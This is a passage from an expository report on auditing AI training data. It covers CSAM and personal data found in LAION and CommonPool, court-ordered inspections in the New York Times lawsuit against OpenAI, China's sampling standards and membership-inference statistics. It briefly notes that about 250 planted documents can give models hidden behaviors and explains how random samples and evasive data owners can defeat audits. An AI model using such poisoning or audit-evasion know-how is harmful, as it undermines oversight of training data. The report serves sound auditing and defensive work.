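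*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported in December 2023 that the dataset included child sexual abuse images. David Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, described the search in an interview, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023). An outside party had told the observatory about suspicious entries. Thiel's team submitted them to PhotoDNA, which matched none of them. PhotoDNA accepted five queries a second by default. Checking every link at that rate would have taken about 37 years, so the team had to choose which links to check.

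They started with the images that LAION's own software had rated most likely to be unsafe, and this time PhotoDNA found matches. The team sent the links to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may legally view such images, to rule out false matches. Next, the team used the dataset's numerical representations of the images to find others with similar content, which produced hundreds of thousands of new images to check with PhotoDNA. They also used a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organization, to look for abuse images that were not on any list. Finally, they compared the dataset's stored fingerprints with a list from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The researchers did not view any of the images.

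Gizmodo reported that PhotoDNA had flagged 3,226 suspected child abuse images. Bloomberg Law's *Large AI Dataset Has Over 1,000 Child Abuse Images, Report Says* (2023) reported that outside organizations had confirmed at least 1,008. About 30% of the links that Thiel's team checked no longer worked, but developers who had downloaded the images earlier might still have them. Thiel's "gut feeling" was that the true total was two to five times what the team had found.

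LAION had used keywords and a classifier to screen the images before release. Thiel pointed out that "underaged", one of the keywords, is a legal concept that an image model has not really learned. He said LAION could have removed all the known images while assembling the dataset if it had worked with a child-safety organization.

LAION withdrew the dataset on December 19, 2023. The files had a public version history, so deleting only the few thousand links to abuse images would have left a public list of them. To avoid this, LAION also removed tens of millions of other links, mostly ones with high scores for unsafe content. It released the cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024.

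To find the illegal images, LAION compared lists of hashes from outside organizations with hashes that it had computed for its own images in early 2023, so its staff did not have to open any links. LAION (2024) published the number of matches for each list:

| Source of the list | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Internet Watch Foundation (UK) | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
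| David Thiel, Stanford Internet Observatory | 3,114 | 1,714 |

In total, 2,236 links matched at least one list, and some matched more than one. LAION called this a "strict upper bound" on links to abuse images known to the British and Canadian organizations, and argued that it refuted suggestions of many thousands. Many of the matched links were probably dead, so the number of working links may have been lower. But the figure is a much weaker limit on what the dataset contained than "strict upper bound" suggests. At most 1,147 links matched the two organizations' lists, so at least 1,089 matched only Thiel's short list, presumably because he had compiled it by searching this dataset. An auditor with only the British list would have found 18 links and might have concluded that the dataset was nearly clean. The comparison also used exact hashes, which would have missed altered copies of images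 on the lists.

The audit also affected the availability of a model. Thiel's report had recommended that distributors stop offering models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safety measures. In 2024 the company Runway removed version 1.5 from the model-hosting site Hugging Face, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). By then people had widely copied and modified it. Thiel had estimated in 2023 that there were probably thousands of models based on it, and cleaning the dataset did not change any of them.

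### Personal data in CommonPool

CommonPool, a successor to LAION-5B from the DataComp project, also lists links to images with captions, 12.8 billion in all. Its curators warned in 2023 that it very probably contained sensitive data. They ran a face detector over the images, and their download script blurs the detected faces by default.

Two years later, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, downloaded a random 0.1% of the dataset and searched it for personal information. They extracted the text visible in the images, then ran Microsoft's Presidio tool on that text and the captions. Presidio flagged names in 1.3 million captions and thousands of supposed government ID numbers, but many of these were false alarms, since it tended to mistake random digits for ID or account numbers. The researchers therefore checked the images themselves before counting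 anything. They found credit cards, driver's licenses, passports and social security numbers, as well as birth certificates and passports belonging to children.

Their search for résumés shows how much work one reliable number takes. A keyword search produced 3,770 candidates, of which 3,634 could still be downloaded. Only 805 were legible résumés or cover letters that did not look fake. For each of these, the researchers looked for a public profile or news article that shared at least three details with it, and they confirmed 168 people. Scaling this up to the full dataset, they estimated 136,000 to 200,000 such images. The true number of résumés is certainly higher, because the keywords were in English and people without a public profile were not counted.

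The researchers also tested the face blurring by running Amazon's face detector on 100,000 images. It found faces in 1,445 images where the curators' detector had found none, and a manual check confirmed human faces in 854 of those. At that rate, the full dataset would contain at least 100 million images with unblurred faces. Most of the faces were small and hard to identify, but the researchers also saw screenshots with clear profile pictures beside full names.

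By April 2025, about a fifth of the links in the sample no longer worked, and in about a fifth of those cases the website had denied access. The auditors therefore saw a different dataset from the one a developer could have downloaded in 2023. Users had downloaded the DataComp datasets 2.2 million times by the time of the audit, but Hong and colleagues could not determine whether any popular commercial model had been trained on CommonPool.

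### What a clean scan proves

If a scan flags an item and a person confirms it, the corpus contains the kind of material the scan was looking for. A scan that flags nothing is much harder to interpret, because the corpus may contain no such material or the detector may be unable to recognize it. PhotoDNA found nothing in the first entries that Thiel's team submitted, but the dataset turned out to contain more than a thousand confirmed abuse images.

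If a corpus contains *N* forbidden items and a detector catches a fraction *r* of them, then *N*(1 − *r*) items remain. An auditor whose detector flags nothing knows neither *N* nor *r*. CommonPool's curators measured that their face detector caught about 91% of faces, but it still left faces unblurred in at least 100 million images.

Auditors can estimate *r* by testing the detector on known forbidden items, but the estimate applies only to items of the same kind. For abuse images, child-protection organizations have spent years collecting examples. But people can write the same pathogen protocol in many ways and languages, so fingerprints of known files would be of limited use. An auditor would have to rely mostly on word lists and classifiers, and the C4 audit shows that word lists can badly misclassify documents.

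A detector can also perform well at its own task but be wrong for the audit. *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023), a comparison of two LAION datasets, found some correlation between hateful captions and LAION's scores for unsafe images. Filtering by those scores would therefore remove some hateful captions, but an image's low score would not show that its caption was free of hateful text.

An accurate report of a clean result would name the detector, its measured miss rate, the date and the copy of the dataset inspected. LAION came fairly close when it described Re-LAION-5B as free of links to suspected abuse images known to its partners as of July 2024. Calling the dataset "free of abuse images" would be a broader claim, which nobody had tested.

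### Testing models trained on audited data

Thiel's scan of LAION-5B found illegal images, but the scan alone could not establish which of them had been used to train a model. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, said it had filtered the LAION data before training, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023).

A few audits have examined both a dataset and models trained on it. Dodge's team tested a question-answering model built on T5 and therefore partly trained on C4. They asked it 294,000 questions that forced a choice between two ethnicities, such as which of two women, identified by ethnicity, was a bad driver. The model tended to favor "Jewish" and disfavor "Arab". In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally charged words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". The two findings agree, but the researchers chose these two groups after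 seeing the model's answers, and they said they had not shown a causal link.

*On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) compared LAION-400M, a set of 400 million captioned images, with the much larger LAION-2B-en. The researchers ran 3.2 million captions from the first and 12.8 million from the second through software that detects hateful, targeted and aggressive language. The share of captions it flagged was nearly 12% higher in the larger dataset. They then tested models of the same size and design trained on each dataset. The models matched photographs of faces to one of eight labels, "human being" and seven offensive alternatives. With the larger dataset, the tendency to choose "criminal" doubled for Black women and rose fivefold for Black men.

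Both measures got worse, but a 12% rise in flagged captions gave no reason to expect a fivefold increase in a particular racist error. The detector scored hateful language of any kind, including violent pornography, and did not measure how often captions linked Black people with crime. The larger dataset also had about five times as many images and different contents throughout, so the increase in hateful captions may not have caused the change in the models. A later audit by Al Sahili and colleagues also found more bias in models trained on the larger dataset. Girrbach and colleagues take this as a sign that the composition of the data matters more than its size.

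Girrbach's team measured a property of the data that was closer to the behavior they wanted to predict. They used software to find people in every LAION-400M image they could still download and label each person's perceived gender and race. For each of more than 2,000 words for social roles, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", they calculated how often the accompanying images showed women and how often they showed men. Then they tested whether CLIP models, which score how well a picture matches a text, matched each word more closely to pictures of women or of men. Because they compared many words within the same model, differences in design or training between models could not explain the pattern across words.

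A straight-line fit from the data to the model accounted for 57% to 71% of the variation between words, depending on the test photographs. Two versions of Stable Diffusion gave similar results, 64% and 63%. Those models were trained on parts of LAION-5B, however, and the researchers had to assume that the proportions were similar. Among these audits, this is the strongest evidence that counting things in training data can reveal something about model behavior. It is still a correlation, and experiments that retrain models on altered data are better suited to establishing causes. The fit also leaves roughly a third of the variation unexplained, even though the researchers chose a simple bias and counted it directly.

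The same approach gave no clear answer for race. In the dataset, people whom the software labeled Middle Eastern appeared about three times as often as expected in images with crime-related captions. But too few images of non-white people appeared alongside the words for social roles to test whether the models had learned a corresponding bias.

Removing content from a dataset can also fail to remove the related behavior. CommonPool's curators trained models on images with blurred faces and found that the models could still guess race and gender much better than chance. They suspected that the models had used other parts of the images or that the blurring had missed some faces, and the later audit confirmed that it had missed a great many.

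Thiel gave a similar explanation for why early versions of Stable Diffusion could produce child abuse images. He said that the training data included some abuse images but also many ordinary pictures of children and explicit pictures of adults, and that these models are very good at combining concepts. Finding and removing every illegal image would have left the other two kinds in the dataset. Thiel began the project hoping that deleting the illegal links would solve the problem, but by the end he thought that anyone who kept using these datasets would need to make more drastic changes, such as removing all explicit material or all images of children.

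## Inspections of closed training data

An outsider needs the developer's cooperation or a court order to search a closed corpus. Researchers have tested a way for developers to cooperate without showing anyone the data, and copyright plaintiffs have used the courts. China instead requires companies to check random samples of their own data or hire someone to do it.

### Running an auditor's code on hidden data

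OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for working with private data, compares the usual ways of giving outsiders access in *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)*. A company can publish its data, but few companies will. It can invite auditors to a secure site, which is slow and expensive. Or it can build an interface that answers a fixed set of questions, but auditors can't use it to ask anything else. OpenMined proposes that the owner give auditors fake data to write code against, then decide whether to run that code on the real data.

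OpenMined and EleutherAI's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* describes a demonstration of this method on a private dataset that EleutherAI hosted. The evaluator, who never saw the real documents, first received mock data in the same format but with none of their contents. The evaluator wrote a search program, tested it on the mock data and submitted it to EleutherAI for review. EleutherAI approved the program, ran it on the real data and inspected the results before releasing a summary.

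The dataset had more than 200,000 documents, most of them ordinary web text. The UK government's AI Safety Institute had supplied some that were rich in information about three fairly harmless biological agents, which stood in for dangerous pathogens. These were *Bacillus subtilis* (a soil bacterium), the influenza virus and respiratory syncytial virus, or RSV. The search program used a standard method called TF-IDF, which ranks a document higher if it uses a search term often and few other documents use it. Because the researchers knew which documents were relevant, they could grade the results:

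| Search term | Recall | Precision | Share of the dataset returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| "subtilis" | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.01% |
| "influenza" | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.03% |
| "RSV" | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.03% |

Precision is the share of returned documents that were relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that the search returned. The search for "RSV" therefore returned mostly irrelevant documents, and the search for "influenza" missed 43% of the relevant ones. OpenMined and EleutherAI suggest that "subtilis" did best because people write it in fewer ways. Many of the missed documents were about products and reagents.

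The researchers wanted to know only whether the data contained each agent. A search with recall of 0.57 is often enough to show that an agent is present, because it has to find only one relevant document, but finding none is much weaker evidence that the agent is absent.

An auditor of a commercial corpus would have no list of the relevant documents, so they could not calculate recall on the real data. OpenMined and EleutherAI advise evaluators to measure how well their search works before they submit it. That requires realistic test documents, which the auditor would have to find elsewhere because mock data show only the format. The auditor also cannot read the missed documents to improve the search. The researchers suggest the owner could release a small sample for this purpose.

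The most serious limit is that the evaluator cannot be sure the owner ran the query as written, or on the promised data. OpenMined and EleutherAI leave this problem for future work. EleutherAI had no reason to cheat in a demonstration of its own method, but a company with something to hide could run the query on a cleaned copy and return a plausible summary. It would also know what the evaluator was looking for, because it reviews the code first. To rule this out, the evaluator would need separate proof that the data are the ones the developer trained on. Even an honest result would support only a claim about what the data contain, because the evaluator had no access to a model.

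### Court-ordered inspection in copyright cases

A court can order a company to open its data and punish it for hiding evidence. According to Futurism, the first outsiders OpenAI allowed to see its training data represented authors, including Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates, who had sued it in California. A federal magistrate judge adopted inspection rules that the two sides had agreed on. Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reports that the rules provided for a secure room and a computer cut off from the internet and other networks.

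More is on the public record about the lawsuit that *The New York Times* filed against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Several other publishers have since brought related cases. In a joint filing, the publishers describe two central questions: how much of their content OpenAI used for training, and how often its models "regurgitate" that content to users (News Plaintiffs, 2026). The inspection of the training data was meant to answer only the first.

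The publishers had a big advantage over an auditor looking for pathogen protocols, because they owned copies of the articles they were looking for and could search for matching text.

In February 2024 the *Times* asked for a list of every item in the training datasets. OpenAI offered to let the plaintiffs inspect the pre-training data for ChatGPT's models "that it locates after a reasonable search", so the inspection would be only as complete as that search. At a hearing that September, OpenAI told the court that it had no tools to search the data efficiently. The court ordered it to set up what the parties called a "sandbox", a single room in San Francisco where the plaintiffs' lawyers and experts could search the data on laptops that OpenAI provided.

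The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025), which is public, sets detailed rules for another inspection in the same litigation. It covers data that Microsoft held for post-training OpenAI's models, but not OpenAI's own corpus. Only lawyers, experts and others cleared for the case's most confidential material may see the data. They must show government identification, sign a log each day and work on a secured laptop in a room where phones, cameras and storage devices are forbidden. Microsoft may watch from outside the room.

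The laptop comes with search tools, and the inspectors can request more software, which they must supply a week ahead and Microsoft must approve. With notice, they can run automated searches around the clock. They may write down file names, numbers of hits and match scores, but may not copy the data into their notes. They must request any extract they need for a court filing, and Microsoft can object that they are asking for too much. An auditor could do serious work under these rules, but the findings are confidential, so the public learns only what the parties put in open filings. Record companies suing the music generator Udio also have a court-approved inspection protocol, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Hellerstein order re stipulated training data inspection protocol* (2025).

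During the first week of the inspection in San Francisco, the News Plaintiffs complained of nearly a dozen disruptions. They said that OpenAI had refused to install some of their software and had shut down running searches. Then, on November 14, 2024, OpenAI engineers erased the publishers' search data from one of the two virtual machines (simulated computers) set aside for the work. The publishers' lawyers and experts had spent more than 150 hours searching that month by the time the publishers complained to the court the following week, according to *OpenAI accidentally deleted potential evidence in NY Times copyright lawsuit (updated)*.

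The two sides disagree about how much this mattered. Yadav (2024), in *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder*, reported that the publishers had to redo weeks of work at significant cost. OpenAI wrote in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that a settings change requested by the *Times* had wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive, but that no actual data were lost and the *Times* only had to rerun its searches. The publishers spent another three months negotiating searches that OpenAI would run itself, which left them in much the same position as the evaluator in OpenMined's demonstration.

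In July 2026 the publishers asked the judge to sanction OpenAI for what they called two years of misrepresentation about its ability to search its data. O'Brien and Noveck (2026), in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, reported that the request relied on recent testimony by an OpenAI employee. The publishers argue that the testimony shows OpenAI had already searched for their content, but the public version of their filing redacts most of the relevant passages. OpenAI had earlier told the court that the tool the publishers pointed to did not do what they were asking for. Whether or not the publishers are right, they needed at least fourteen motions and eleven hearings to get that far, and few auditors could afford similar litigation.

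To learn how often ChatGPT reproduces news articles, the parties examined its outputs, and OpenAI produced a sample of 20 million conversations. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) summarizes an October brief in which OpenAI said its expert had found 24 verbatim reproductions in the sample, or about one in every 830,000 conversations. OpenAI added that the publishers' experts had found similarly low rates. The publishers want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample because, they say, the company deleted billions of conversations and replaced about a tenth of those the publishers had selected.

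Neither side could have calculated a regurgitation rate by counting articles in the corpus, because the rate also depends on what OpenAI does after training. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that the judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million output logs from before it introduced a filter to block regurgitation.

OpenAI also claimed in its October brief that it used a blocklist to filter out the publishers' domains and that it did not fine-tune GPT-3 on the New York Times Annotated Corpus. An inspector could test how well the blocklist worked by searching the training data for pages from those domains. The statement about GPT-3 is a lineage claim, and finding the collection on OpenAI's servers would not disprove it. The inspector would need records of which files the company used in the fine-tuning runs.

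In early November 2026, the publishers, who were asserting rights in 10.8 million works, were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). The main issue is fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. A ruling on that would settle whether OpenAI was allowed to train on the articles, but would reveal little about how well an outsider can inspect a corpus.

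### China's sampling rule

China's technical standards include numerical criteria for checking training data. In February 2024, TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003), which sets out how a company should assess a generative AI service and its training data. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, the document supports the security assessment that China's interim rules on generative AI call for. Companies submit the assessment report when they file a service with the authorities.

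Under the 2024 document, people must check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the training data by hand, and at least 96% of them must pass. A random sample of at least 10% of the data must also be checked with keyword lists and classifiers, and at least 98% of that sample must pass. An item passes if it contains none of 31 listed risks, which include inciting people to subvert state power, obscenity, age discrimination, copyright infringement and violations of privacy.

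GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard based on this document, took effect on November 1, 2025. The standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), keeps the same sample sizes and pass rates but applies them separately to text, images, audio and video. Both documents also contain a rule against companies using a source, such as a website or an open dataset, if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy".

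The list of risks does not mention dangerous biology, so a virology paper would normally pass the sampling test. The 2024 document separately tells companies to pay attention to AI that people could use to create biological or chemical weapons, but this is not part of the test.

The company can do the assessment itself or hire an outside firm. If it does the work in-house, the people responsible for the company, the safety assessment and its legal review must sign the report, and the company's legal representative may sign in two of those roles. This makes senior people answerable for the result, but an assessment in which the company selects and grades its own sample is not an independent audit.

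A manual check of exactly 4,000 items fails if 161 or more are bad. Under the 2024 document, the company then records that it "does not conform" and explains why. It can argue that another measure achieves the same effect, or describe how it plans to meet the requirement. The report's overall conclusion is then that the company partially meets the requirements. The document sets no automatic penalty.

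The 2025 standard rates data "compliant" only if they pass both the manual and the automated check. But the sample sizes and pass rates are in an appendix marked "for reference". The main text requires companies to filter all training data but sets no pass rate for the data as a whole. In a note on its translation, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how fast Chinese companies compete and release models.

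A company that passes the data check must still test its model. TC260 requires it to ask the model at least 1,000 questions and get acceptable answers at least 90% of the time. In another test, the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer.

### How much a random sample can miss

A sample of 4,000 items is large enough to show whether a corpus is mostly clean. If 5% of the items were bad, the corpus would pass the 96% threshold less than 1% of the time. But a corpus of a billion items could contain 40 million bad ones and still meet the threshold. A claim that a corpus contains no material of some kind is much harder to support, even if every sampled item is clean.

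Suppose a fraction *p* of the corpus is bad. The chance that one randomly chosen item is clean is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* items are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An auditor who wants 95% confidence asks how large *p* could be before a completely clean sample would have less than a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

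When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

For 4,000 clean items, *p* is 3/4,000, or 0.075%. In a corpus of a billion items, up to about 750,000 could still be bad.

The same formula gives the sample size needed to find something rare. If *k* bad items are hidden among *N*, then *p* = *k*/*N*, and the auditor needs

*n* ≈ 3*N*/*k*

items for a 95% chance of drawing at least one. The table applies this to a corpus of a billion documents:

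| Bad documents in a billion | Random sample needed |
|---|---|
| 40 million | 75 |
| 750,000 | 4,000 |
| 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 250 | 12 million |

The last row matters because about 250 planted documents have been enough to give models a hidden behavior in poisoning experiments. At one minute per document, 100 people working full time would need about a year to read 12 million documents. A sample of 4,000 would have about a one-in-1,000 chance of including any of the 250.

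These figures assume that the reader recognizes every bad document. If a reader or a program recognizes only a fraction *r* of them, the required sample grows to 3*N*/(*rk*). With the recall of 0.57 from the influenza search, the sample grows from 12 million documents to about 21 million. The formula also assumes that the auditor draws at random from the whole corpus, which the auditor cannot confirm if the company supplies the sample.

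Software can check far more documents than people can. In a corpus of this size, China's 10% sample would cover 100 million documents and include, on average, about 25 of the 250. A keyword list or classifier might miss them, especially if they were written to look harmless. Even if the software flagged all 25, the corpus could pass, because the 98% threshold allows up to 2 million bad documents in the sample.

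An auditor can do better by sampling each source separately. If all 250 documents came from one website that contributed 100,000 pages, a random sample of about 1,200 of its pages would have a 95% chance of including one. The auditor would need a full list of sources and the number of documents from each, which is more detail than most published summaries give. Someone who planted the documents could spread them across many websites, in which case the auditor would again need a sample in the millions.

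## Statistical tests that infer training data from a model's outputs

An auditor who cannot see the training data can still look for traces of it in the model. A model usually predicts a passage slightly better after training on it, and membership inference uses this difference to estimate whether a given item was in the training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, showed that this could work on classifiers built with Google's and Amazon's commercial services. They treated it as an attack on privacy, since learning that someone's record is in a hospital dataset reveals something about that person, but an auditor can use the same method.

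### How the test works and how its errors mislead

The auditor gives the model a text and reads off the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. The average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities is the loss:

loss = −(1/*L*) × Σ log *p*(token *t* | all earlier tokens)

Here *L* is the number of tokens, and a lower loss means better prediction. The simplest test flags any text whose loss is below a threshold as likely training data. But a standard license notice has a low loss in almost any model, so better tests correct for how predictable the text would be even to a model that hadn't trained on it. Some divide the loss by the size of the compressed text. The strongest compare the loss with that of a reference model, which is similar but was trained without the text.

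The test statistic is the score the auditor computes for each text. The true positive rate is the share of members (texts in the training data) that the test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags. Researchers also report the AUC, which is the chance that a random member's score points more strongly to membership than a random non-member's. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

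Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured these rates under nearly ideal conditions. They repeated the midtraining of a small Olmo model, a predecessor of Olmo 3, with some documents swapped in. To choose these documents, they matched candidates into 7,814 pairs by source, length and difficulty, then picked one from each pair at random. Their reference model was the Allen Institute's original, trained on the same data in the same order apart from the swaps, which is a closer match than any real auditor would have. On documents that were new to the model and appeared once, the test's AUC was 0.767, but at a false positive rate of 1% it detected only 3.8% of the members.

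A false positive rate of 1% sounds strict, but its effect depends on how many of the candidates are members. Applied to 100,000 candidate documents, these rates would give:

| Members among the candidates | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (0.2%) | 8 | 998 | 0.8% |
| 5,000 (5%) | 190 | 950 | 17% |
| 50,000 (50%) | 1,900 | 500 | 79% |

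In the first row, more than 99 of every 100 accusations would be false. When an auditor searches the web for whatever a developer might have used, the situation is usually closer to the first row than the last.

Some documents are easier to detect than others. With a threshold set separately for each source, the test caught 52% of short posts from the question-and-answer network StackExchange. Detection also rose with repetition, from about 41% of scientific papers that appeared four times to 79% of those that appeared eight times, though each figure comes from only about 100 pairs.

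### Why early results looked better

To test membership inference, researchers need texts they know the model did not train on, and many have used texts written after its training cutoff. WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark, labels Wikipedia material from before 2017 as members and material from after 2023 as non-members. Researchers have reported AUCs of around 0.8 for several methods on such benchmarks.

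In 2024 several groups showed that many of these successes had little to do with training. An article that mentions events of 2023 is easy to distinguish from one written in 2016, even without a language model. Das and colleagues found that simple classifiers could beat the published methods on several benchmarks without using the model. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), among other works, compared members with non-members from the same source and found that the methods often barely beat guessing.

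This left open whether membership inference could not work on language models or researchers had only tried weak versions. The strong versions need many reference models, and training even one large model takes a lot of compute. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters on random subsets of C4. For each text, they could compare the loss of the model under test with the losses of models that had and had not trained on that text. With 128 reference models and one pass through the data, which is common in pre-training, the AUC stayed below 0.7 at every model size. Ten passes raised it to about 0.8 for one model.

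The test therefore works, but not well, and an outsider could not train 128 copies of a frontier model to run it. Methods that need less compute still do no better on carefully matched texts. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) matched members and non-members on quality, date and wording wherever they could, and the best of 18 methods reached an average AUC of 0.68. When they deliberately mismatched the two groups, the AUC of some methods changed by as much as 0.42, so a poor choice of comparison texts can badly distort an audit's result.

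### Testing a whole collection

A publisher may care more about whether a developer used its archive than about any one article. Use of an archive is easier to detect because weak evidence accumulates across documents. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, one appearance in training raised the probability of each token by only about 2% on average. But the inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs, and 13 pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting the training at the 5% significance level. The test needed 14 pairs when the reference model was trained on the same data in a different order. It needed 87 when the reference was the version from just before midtraining, which the Allen Institute had published and any outsider could download.

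These numbers depend on well-matched comparison texts. Most of the inserted text came from scientific papers on arXiv, and training on it also made other arXiv papers more predictable to the model, including ones it never saw. This spillover was larger than the effect of training on a particular paper. When the researchers compared 13 unused arXiv papers with unused StackExchange posts, the test wrongly concluded in more than 99.9% of trials that the model had trained on the papers. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, had already warned that such tests often flag items that closely resemble training items, and that a company could use these false positives in court to discredit an auditor.

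Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, published in November, offer tests for single documents, for whole collections and for picking out the suspicious documents in a collection. The document test splits a text into chunks, scores each chunk and combines the scores so that a few revealing passages are not averaged away. It then compares the result with the scores of *n* documents known to be absent from training. If *b* of them score at least as high, the p-value is

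*p* = (1 + *b*)/(*n* + 1)

A text that scores higher than all 99 comparison documents gets a p-value of 0.01. The collection test checks whether the scores of the whole collection are distributed differently from those of the comparison documents. It repeatedly shuffles which documents belong to which group to estimate how often chance would produce so large a difference. The framework picks out individual documents using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way to limit the expected share of flagged documents that were not in the training data.

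The framework guarantees that false alarms stay below the chosen rate, even in small samples, provided that the comparison documents are exchangeable with the non-members under test. This means that swapping them would not change the joint distribution of the scores. If the condition holds only approximately, the bound on false alarms loosens by the size of the departure. There is no matching guarantee about misses, so the researchers measured those in experiments. For the last two columns, half the documents in each collection were members:

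| Data under test | Members caught at a 1% false positive rate | Collections flagged | Members named, with a 10% limit on false accusations |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers used in pre-training | 15.6% | about 75% to 100% | under 10% |
| Synthetic web text, fine-tuning (10 passes) | 15.2% | 96.7% to 100% | under a third |
| Medical questions and answers, fine-tuning (2 passes) | 53.5% | 100% | about 75% |

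The lower figure for arXiv is for collections of 30 papers and the higher one is for collections of 100. An auditor could thus be confident that a developer had used some of a publisher's papers without being able to name most of them. The collection test is much weaker when the developer used only a small part of the collection. When 10% of the documents in a collection were in the training data, the test flagged between 9% and 26% of the synthetic-text collections.

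The auditor needs the model's token probabilities, some documents already known to be in or out of the training data and, for fine-tuning data, access to the model the developer started from. Niu and colleagues suggest that the developer could help establish which documents it used or withheld, which would make the auditor partly dependent on the company under audit. Poor comparison documents also caused errors here. When too many of the medical ones had long answers, false accusations exceeded the 10% limit in collections that contained few training documents.

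### Why reinforcement learning leaves weaker traces

In fine-tuning, each update makes a particular answer more likely, and an auditor who has that answer can measure its loss. In reinforcement learning, there is no fixed text on which to measure the loss, because the model writes its own answers, often several to each prompt, and the update favors those that score above the group's average.

Many prompts also teach the model very little. A common algorithm, GRPO, weights each answer by

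(score − group average)/(group standard deviation)

If the answers to a prompt are all right or all wrong, each score equals the average, so training on that prompt doesn't favor any answer. Many developers also penalize the model for moving far from its starting point, which weakens the remaining traces.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, look for changes in a model's behavior on a prompt. They sample several answers before and after reinforcement learning, then compare how often the answers are correct and measure how far the token probabilities have moved. On math prompts, their method reached AUCs between 0.71 and 0.84. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it identified 7% to 15% of the training prompts, while adapted versions of older methods identified at most 1.6%.

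Results varied greatly between prompts. For one model, the AUC was 0.88 on prompts where training had changed the success rate or the model succeeded only some of the time, but 0.53 on prompts it could already solve. Most false alarms were easy prompts that the model had not trained on but had become better at through general improvement. The auditor in these tests had the model's weights, the version from before reinforcement learning, a working grader and labeled prompts from the same source. An outsider could get most of this for some open models, but would need the company's help for a closed one.

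*Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026) describes a test that requires much less access, but the auditor has to act before training. The test checks whether a provider is breaking a promise not to train on documents that customers upload. The auditor uploads documents containing a rare marker, asks for answers with an odd feature, such as a particular string of emojis, and rates those answers highly. If the provider trains on the documents and ratings together, the model should become slightly more likely to produce the feature when the marker is present. The auditor doesn't need the model's weights but does need to see token probabilities, which some commercial interfaces provide.

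The researchers trained 100 small models for each of two tasks, half of which violated the promise. Planted examples made up 1% of the data. At a false positive rate of 10%, the test detected 67% of the violations in question answering and 60% in summarizing meetings. Planting random strings and checking whether the model had memorized them worked little better than guessing. The reward model, which does the grading, had learned a strong preference for the odd feature, but only about a fifth of that preference reached the final model. When planted examples made up less than 0.1% of the data, the signal disappeared.

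These error rates are too high to justify accusing a single company. If one provider in 20 broke its promise, only about a quarter of the providers the test flagged would be guilty.

### Whether a test can prove training on a particular text

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that better methods will not rescue membership inference as proof. To convince a judge, an auditor has to show that the model would be unlikely to score the text this way if the developer had left it out. For a text *x* and a model *f*, the relevant false positive rate is

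Pr[the test flags *x* | *f* trained without *x*]

The false positive rate for a text *x* is the probability, over repeated training runs without *x*, that the test wrongly indicates the model was trained on it. The auditor cannot measure this rate directly, because they have one finished model, do not know the rest of the corpus and cannot afford to train the model again. Running the test on other texts measures how often this one model triggers a false positive on those texts, which may differ from the rate for *x*. Suppose the test flags any text the model predicts very well. If half of all models trained without *x* would happen to predict it that well, but none would predict the comparison texts well, the comparison would suggest a false positive rate of zero when the true rate is one half.

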